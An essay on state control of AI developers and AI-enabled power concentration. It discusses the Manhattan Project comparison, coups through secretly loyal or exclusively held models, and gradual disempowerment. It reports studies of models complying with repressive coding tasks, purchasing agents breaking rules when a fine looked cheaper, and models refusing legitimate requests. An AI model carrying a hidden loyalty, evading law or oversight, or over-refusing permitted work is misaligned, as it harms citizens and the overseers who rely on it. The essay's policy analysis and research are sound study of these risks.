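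The Fifth Amendment requires the American government to pay "just compensation" for private property that it takes for public use, which normally means the market price. After the army temporarily took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government also had to compensate the owner for lost customers. An AI developer that lost foreign customers during a takeover could make the same claim for a much larger sum.

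OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were together worth nearly $4 trillion in June, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Much of SpaceX's value lies in rockets and satellites, but buying Anthropic alone would cost close to $1 trillion. Sanders calls his proposed transfer of shares a tax, and a government owes no compensation for a valid tax. Shareholders would surely argue that taking half the shares of a few chosen companies amounts to seizure.

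### How far the atomic comparison goes

Supporters of a government project often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it from 1942, spent about $2 billion (roughly $35–40 billion today) and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Companies such as DuPont built and operated plants under contract, but the government owned the plants and what they made. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the work to a civilian commission. The act also made the government the only lawful owner of fissile material and nearly all the facilities that produced it, barred patents on atomic weapons, and made information about such weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.

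When the US government built the atomic bomb, there was no existing industry to buy out. The government paid for nearly everything itself and took little from anyone. Private investors have already paid for AI development, and buying Anthropic would cost roughly 25 times as much as the whole Manhattan Project. The government would then also have to pay to train new models, which investors fund now.

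A government that takes over an AI company cannot make its researchers stay. The scientists at Los Alamos worked for modest salaries because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Many leading AI researchers are rich enough to resign, and many are foreign citizens, whom secrecy rules like those of 1946 could exclude. In June, a ban on foreign access covered Anthropic's own employees within hours. A government could offer researchers more computing power than any company has, and in a war many would probably join.

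The Manhattan Project built the bomb for one customer, the US government, while American AI developers sell to people, companies and governments in many countries. If the US government took over a developer, those customers would have to decide whether to trust a government-run service. Some would move to Chinese models or to Mistral, and the developer would lose their revenue. The government could let the civilian business carry on as before, but the more it did so, the less its project would resemble the Manhattan Project.

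The US government alone had the atomic bomb in 1945, but in 2026 several American developers have AI models of similar strength to one another, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI has come close. If the government took over one company, the others would keep running, so it would have to take over all of them or forbid them to compete. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on nuclear technology through control of uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which a state can count and restrict, though it could not recall models that developers have already published.

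The comparison with the Manhattan Project is more useful for showing how a secret project escapes democratic control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and even they were told very little. Truman, who would decide whether to use the bomb, learned of it only after he became president. The secrecy kept most of Congress uninformed but did not keep out Soviet spies, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

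### Should companies or democracies govern AGI?

Forethought's case for public control starts from the extreme possibility that the first AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence. Whoever builds it would decide whom it obeys, and its owners could automate most of the economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. The project's rules would then in effect become the constitution of a world government. Corporate governance was not designed for that role, and a chief executive might ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, ultimate power would belong to the largest shareholders. Democracies have more legitimacy than companies and a long record of governing political power.

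Forethought presents this as unfinished work and says only that the scenario makes a government-led project more desirable, not that it would be best overall. Part of its reasoning favours private developers. It considers a company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government has an army, can monitor the company and can step in, whereas a government project has no such power above it. Forethought therefore proposes involving several governments, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. But if only one government is willing, the argument from legitimacy favours a government project while the argument from checks on power favours a company.

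The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AGI in regulated private companies. In his "open global investment" model, people and governments worldwide could buy shares in the developer, with any one country limited to perhaps 20%. The host government could still set safety standards, block products or halt development. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, and the company could put data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom thinks long-established property rights may hold up better under strain than a new institution, and that rival powers may race less hard if they own part of the leading developer.

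Bostrom also disputes the idea that a national project would be fairer. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned equal shares in a nationalised project and nobody else owned any, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96 (1 minus 0.042). He estimates that the coefficient for the world's stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, so wide private ownership is slightly more equal by this measure.

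That is a comparison of wealth, but the dispute is mostly about power. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares with one. If founders' shares made up 1% of the stock and ordinary shares the rest, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and wants votes spread widely, but technology founders often insist on keeping control, whereas American citizens can at least vote against a president. The next Congress could also repeal the promise not to nationalise, and a government might most want to nationalise in exactly the emergency the promise was meant to cover.

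### One project or several

A single project could be safer in some ways. The state would have fewer buildings to guard and fewer people to vet. The project's researchers could spend three months fixing a dangerous model without losing customers to a rival, which is difficult for any company acting alone. The government could also negotiate with China more easily, because it could promise to slow down without first persuading the heads of several companies.

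An earlier Forethought essay, from December 2024, tentatively argued against having just one Western AGI project. It considered the effects on the race and on security uncertain. Merging Western developers would end the race between them, but China may respond to an openly national project by spending more on its own. A single project may be better protected, but it would give spies one obvious target. It would more clearly concentrate power, because whoever controlled it would have abilities that nobody else in the West could match.

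Competition between developers also gives the public protections that a government project would have to create deliberately. Rival developers test each other's claims and hire each other's dissenters, and employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court. If everyone worked for one state laboratory, a researcher who objected to a surveillance tool would have no rival developer to join. Leaders who wanted to keep power illegally would need the cooperation of one organisation instead of several. A legislature could set up a separate inspectorate and give the opposition a role in overseeing it, but Congress took decades to separate the regulation of atomic energy from its promotion.

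The case for a single project is strongest if AGI turns into superintelligence within months and rivals cannot catch the leader. If progress is slower or several developers stay close together, a state would give up useful competition and create a monopoly itself to prevent one that might never arise.

### Why contracts may be enough, and what could change that

A government mostly wants to use the best models for lawful purposes, rely on them in a crisis and keep them from its enemies. The US government has got much of this without owning an AI company. Eight companies agreed to put their technology on classified networks after the Pentagon insisted on lawful use as the standard. Under the June memorandum, agencies can require a supplier to give up its ability to switch a model off. The government used export law to take Fable 5 off the market in an evening. If a supplier disappoints, the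 government can replace it, and private investors bear the loss.

This kind of pressure also has drawbacks. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the campaign against Anthropic made contractors cautious while public use of Claude surged. Unlike an owner, a customer cannot order a developer to stop its most dangerous research, keep its best engineers from leaving, or claim its profits for displaced workers. But regulation could stop the research and taxes could redirect the profits, which leaves few reasons for a takeover as long as the government has a choice of suppliers.

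A state takeover would become much more likely if one developer gained a long lead in a capability that could decide a war, and then either refused to let the government use it or failed to stop a foreign state from stealing it. Officials would then find it hard to explain why they had left the system under private control. The weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed on 5 December were nearly as important as such a capability. But both companies had found them and told the government, so the National Security Agency asked for a pause in the research and did not need to seize anything.

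After such a shock, a president would still need Congress. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many of them want tighter control of AI companies, but they may not want to hand those companies to Trump. Forethought expects a government to step in anyway if a private company gets close to AGI, and worries that it would set up the project hastily and without its allies. A law written in a week might detail how to take control but include very little on who could inspect the project or when the government would have to give it up.

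## AI in place of officials who could refuse an order

A lawful, elected government that took over an AI developer, or bought enough AI from one, could give the work of many officials, police and soldiers to systems that obey its leaders. No democracy has done this. ICE still needs a person to make each arrest, and robots cannot yet police a city. Governments could automate office work much sooner, because developers already sell agents that do days of professional work.

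### Why unlawful orders need many people

A leader who wants to jail political opponents cannot do it alone. Officials have to draw up a list and find the addresses, lawyers have to write a justification, police have to make the arrests, and guards have to hold the prisoners. Any of them can refuse or resign. Some may comply but leak the order to a journalist or testify about it years later.

Refusals of this kind mattered in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that his commander had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building. He did not, and he told a unit coming to support him to wait on the far side of a bridge. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously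 to lift martial law. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025 and credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The fewer people an unlawful plan needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse to take part or expose it. Suppose a plan needs 200 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 10 people, that chance rises to about 82%.

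The figures are invented, and real people influence each other. Fear can silence a whole office, and one refusal can encourage others. But copies of the same model are far more alike than any group of people. If one copy accepts an order, the other 199 probably will too, so extra copies add almost no protection. This similarity could also help the public, because a model that reliably refused an unlawful order would refuse it in every office.

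People also obey the law because they fear punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their bosses and have no reason to follow the law except to keep those bosses out of trouble. It gives the hypothetical example of a prisoner who will go blind without daily medicine. To punish the prisoner, a human warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold it. The prisoner can sue the warden for damages, which the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because the relevant statute covers only a "person". The medical staff would not be liable either, since the AI had deceived them, and some American states are almost immune from suits in their own courts, so the prisoner could be left with no remedy.

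Human officials do not always stop an unlawful policy. Australian officials kept Robodebt going for years after colleagues had warned that it was unlawful. Staff can also obstruct a lawful policy because they dislike it, and a minister could fairly argue that obedient software would give voters more of what they chose. But the lawyers who advised on Robodebt had put their warnings in writing, so a public inquiry could later make officials explain why they had ignored them. If software had done the legal work and been told to find a justification, there might have been no written warning for the inquiry to examine.

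### A sudden seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme version of this danger, in which a small group takes power illegally once it no longer needs many human helpers. The group might include a head of government, a military commander or the leaders of an AI company. The paper identifies three risk factors.

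One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. A head of government could insist that the AI systems replacing officials and soldiers follow the leader's orders, and defend this as ordinary discipline. The arrangement would look harmless until the leader gave an unlawful order.

A model's loyalties could also be secret. Somebody who controls its training might make it serve them while it appears to work normally for everyone else. That person could be an official, an executive at the developer, or a foreign spy.

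The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to much stronger AI. A small group could use it for planning, persuasion or hacking, while the courts and the legislature had only weaker models to help them understand what was happening.

The evidence for these forecasts is uneven. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since developers and the National Security Agency use models before the public can. There is no public evidence that any model in government use has a secret loyalty, though a well-hidden one would leave little evidence. The leaders of a coup would also have to control buildings, streets and power stations, and keep data centres running, which requires technicians who could walk out. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many armed and physical jobs machines can do, which is why the Pentagon's plans for millions of autonomous systems matter.

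### A slow loss of influence

Citizens could also lose influence without a coup or anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens vote, but they also pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator has to keep the secret police reasonably content.

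AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI does most jobs, more tax revenue will come from the companies that own it and less from wages, which have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI also replaces police and soldiers, the government has less reason to worry about offending their families. The government could also get better at predicting and stopping protests. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complicated for people to use without AI of their own.

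The nearest existing example is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and depends less on taxpayers. Such governments can often ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of a few powerful groups. Norway, however, was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive when a state's money no longer comes mainly from its people's work. But Norway still needed Norwegians as teachers, police and soldiers, so its example tests only part of the argument.

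Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome from a severe one. In the mild one, people may be richer and safer than today but have little influence over a government that mostly acts on AI advice. In the severe one, the state treats people as a nuisance to manage, and they may struggle to meet their basic needs. It is hard to say how likely either is, since no society has run without human labour. The mild version is easier to believe, because it could result from many separate decisions that each save money or improve a service.

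Alert officials may be able to stop a coup because particular people break the law at a particular time. A safeguard against unlawful orders would not stop a gradual loss of influence, which may involve no broken laws, no culprits and no clear date.

### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only "law-following" AI in high-stakes roles. Such an agent would be loyal to its bosses within the law. It would refuse illegal orders, and it would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that an agent follows the law before they give it public power.

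The usual alternative is to punish wrongdoing afterwards, but that works badly against a state. Officials often have legal immunity, their employers often pay the damages, and a president can pardon federal crimes. In August 2025 the Institute for Law & AI brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge to discuss the proposal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether lawsuits could control private users of AI agents. But few disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

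A law-following agent needs somebody's interpretation of the law. If it accepts the view of the government's lawyers, it offers no protection when those lawyers are wrong or dishonest. If it relies on an interpretation that the developer trained into it, the developer gains power that nobody voted to give it. The workshop discussed having the agent predict what a court would decide. That is more neutral, but courts disagree, as they did in their opposite rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Even a neutral agent would need a theory of interpretation to settle questions such as whether a statute's words or its purpose should come first.

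The agent also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose it is told to stop a million benefit payments and thinks a court would probably, but not certainly, approve. If all the cases raise the same legal question, they are all lawful or all unlawful, so going ahead risks another Robodebt. A sensible agent would ask once and wait for the answer before stopping any payments, since asking a human lawyer about each one would remove most of the benefit of automation. But American federal courts do not give advice on hypothetical questions, so Congress would have to create a body that could answer quickly.

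Waiting can do harm, since an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target may leave allied soldiers undefended. In ordinary administration, an agent that enforced every rule perfectly would raise the problem in Bullock and colleagues' Tesla example. Existing law may also have gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of large numbers of AI agents learning to get round rules meant to stop people manipulating financial markets.

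In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall sets out the democratic objection to AI models refusing government requests. An official might ask a model to "streamline content moderation workflows", which could be routine administration or preparation for censorship. The information available to the model is often not enough to tell which. If the model refuses every request that might be misused, a private company has in effect decided what an elected government may do.

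Law-following AI answers part of this objection, because its limits come from statutes and courts. Anthropic's disputed restrictions went beyond existing law, but a government that asks only for lawful use has little basis in principle to object when a model refuses an unlawful order. In practice, it would object to who judged the order unlawful. A legislature could address much of that problem by setting the standard itself, having a public body test models against it, and letting a judge overrule a refusal. The developer would then be building to a public specification, but it would still have some influence over how the model behaves, because no test could cover every case.

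### How models have responded to abusive requests

Several experiments published in 2026 give some evidence of how models would behave, though none tested a model working inside a government. In March, Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. The prompts had six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to routine coding jobs on software with an obviously repressive purpose. Other AI models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as resistance.

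Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But all five models complied with almost all the coding jobs. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social-credit database without questioning what the database was for. The coding results are more worrying for an automated bureaucracy because agencies divide their work into small technical tasks. A human programmer would at least know which office they worked in and might hear colleagues talking about the project. Hall had not yet compared the automated grades with human ones.

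A larger experiment, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), covered requests for power in general, from private users as well as officials. The researchers wrote 576 such requests and sent them to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. They also wrote 192 requests that would not shift anyone's power but that models often refuse for other reasons. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60.

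| What the user wanted | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something sensitive that shifted nobody's power | 20.3% |

The models were more careful when more people stood to lose, but on average they still helped with most attempts to take power from a whole society. The requests named a goal but no method, so many may have been lawful. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That could matter in an automated ministry, where many instructions would come from other AI systems.

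Governments can also influence a model through the standing instructions they give it. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each written in eight languages. A judge model scored their responses from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Endorsement rose when the scenario mentioned an emergency, and rose more for a natural disaster than for civil unrest.

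Samway and colleagues then told the models to act as defenders of either government authority or individual rights. In English, the average gap between the two roles was 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 went from 2.27 with no instruction to almost 5 as a defender of authority, but Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. These are older models, and giving an opinion about a policy is not the same as carrying it out. But differences this large suggest that the choice of model and the wording of one instruction could matter a great deal.

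Telling a model what the law requires does not guarantee that it will comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. Their instructions included an environmental rule for large purchases, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Stating the rule was not enough to make the models follow it, and specifying the penalty could backfire, because a model might treat the fine as a cost and decide that breaking the rule was cheaper.

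Results on military law varied just as widely. *WARBENCH* (2026) measured compliance with the law of armed conflict in 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough for portable devices, scored 31.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more questions than Claude but scored 85.0% on those it answered, so frequent refusal was not a sign of better legal judgment.

Refusals can also serve a government's interests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten models, in which Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. They were reluctant to help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. A state that can dictate what models refuse could therefore use their safeguards against its critics.

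Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact rates will change. The differences between models matter more, because a government that wanted its orders followed could choose the most compliant model. It could also remove many of an open-weight model's refusals by training it further.

### Would the other checks hold?

Sceptics can point out that civil servants are only one check on a democratic government. Courts, elections, state governments, rival agencies and competing AI suppliers would all remain, and AI could make some of them stronger.

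Courts can stop an unlawful programme, but they depend on others to carry out their orders, and the US marshals who enforce federal judgments work for the executive. Human officials usually comply because they could be jailed for contempt, whereas an AI system loyal only to its boss would comply only to protect that boss. A system that treated judgments as binding could do better than human officials, since it could apply an injunction to every pending case the same evening. Automation could therefore make courts weaker or stronger, depending on how the government builds its systems.

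Elections are a stronger safeguard, particularly against a gradual loss of citizens' influence. A citizen who has no job and pays no tax still has a vote, and retired people already use theirs to protect their pensions. The American opposition won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, when most of the government's new AI powers were already in place. Thousands of local officials run American elections, and a president cannot replace them with software by decree. But voters can't judge government actions that are hidden from them, and a leader who seized power between elections might cancel the next one.

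American states can oppose a president because they have their own police, prosecutors and courts. A president can take command of a state's National Guard in some circumstances, but not of its police. The states' independence is probably the best protection against a sudden seizure of power while people still do this work. It would weaken if the states and the federal government automated with the same two or three models, because a secret loyalty in one model could then affect both levels of government.

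Rival agencies provide a similar check inside the national government. In South Korea, the deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he had not acted on a military commander's request to help track down politicians. Agencies with separate systems, staff and legal advice could still refuse each other's requests in this way. Moving them all to one shared system would save money but leave nobody in a position to object.

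Competition between suppliers makes it easier to catch a model with a secret loyalty, since one company's model can check another's. It does much less to preserve refusals, because a government can replace a supplier that refuses. The Pentagon, for example, turned to other suppliers after Anthropic declined its terms.

The most hopeful reply is that AI will help the people who watch the government. Hall has proposed research on "political superintelligence", his term for AI that helps citizens govern themselves. An auditor could check every payment instead of a sample. A public defender with 100 clients could have AI read each case file closely, and a legislator with a small staff could question a 2,000-page budget within hours.

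Current models do not always help people who challenge authority. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a test of 18 model configurations on requests to get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help. *Blind Refusal* compares this test with Hall's and reports that models also deferred too much when users wanted to evade authoritarian measures like those in his scenarios.

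The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, reported in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models refused 14% of requests for material criticising permissive governments but 34% of requests for material criticising repressive ones. The people who most need help may therefore be the least likely to get it. Developers could fix much of this with training, and a lawyer asking for ordinary legal research would probably be refused less often than a user asking how to evade a rule.

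Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will keep each other in check, because the same pressures affect all of them. They also warn that fixing one problem can make another worse. For instance, if AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state depended less on them. The warning is fair, but it does not make such payments a mistake, since people with no income would have even less power.

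### Rules, logs and equal access

Developers already publish rules for their models, including promises that they will not help concentrate power illegitimately. Outsiders such as Hall can compare a model's conduct with these promises. Publication would be more useful if it also covered the versions that governments use, which can have looser rules than the public ones, as Anthropic's Claude Gov did. Some of the rules for a targeting system might have to stay secret, but the rule that it must refuse to act against the legislature could be public. Published rules cannot show whether a model has a secret loyalty, so independent testers would have to look for one in the model and its training records.

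*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a public register of every government AI agent, the acts it may take and the person responsible for it. If an agent then billed someone for a debt that had no legal basis, nobody could claim that the computer had decided by itself. The register would have to be complete to work, but an agency might be tempted to leave out its most controversial agents.

Logs could replace some of the evidence that now comes from leaks and testimony. A model could in theory alert a journalist or regulator itself, but *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) stresses that whistleblowing breaks rules and is not simply a useful form of accountability. A model that misunderstood a secret file could do great damage by sending it out. A log that the legislature can open carries less risk because people decide what to do with it.

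A government could afford to have an AI model read all of its agents' logs. If it ran 100,000 agents, each producing 100,000 tokens of records a day on 250 days a year, reading them all would cost about $20 million a year at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million tokens. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has had a budget of about $800 million in recent years. If the model flagged one daily log in a thousand, people would have 25,000 logs a year to check, which would take one person about 14 years at an hour each.

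Getting access to the agents' logs is a bigger obstacle than cost. The executive could classify the logs, delay handing them over, or leave actions out, as agencies did with some Section 702 searches. Congress would need a legal right to the records, and someone other than the agency using the agents would have to control the recording software. Even then, the logs would help only if somebody acted on them, so they would be more useful against slow abuses than against an overnight coup.

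To keep the executive from having much better AI than the bodies that check it, a law could require any developer that supplies the executive with a model to offer the same model to the legislature, the courts, auditors and public defenders at the same time, at public expense. The law would also have to cover access to models before release. Security officials would object that each extra user makes a leak more likely, which is a good reason to give early access to a few cleared auditors instead of every legislator's office. These bodies would also need models from more than one company, so that a hidden flaw in the executive's system would not also affect the systems used to audit it.

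None of these measures replaces a soldier who can refuse an order to enter parliament. A legislature could keep that protection by requiring that humans, rather than AI, carry out certain acts, such as arresting someone, guarding prisoners, counting votes or using force inside the country. This would be slower and more expensive. It would also work only if those people had the time, information and legal protection to refuse, which an officer with an app and a daily arrest target may not have.
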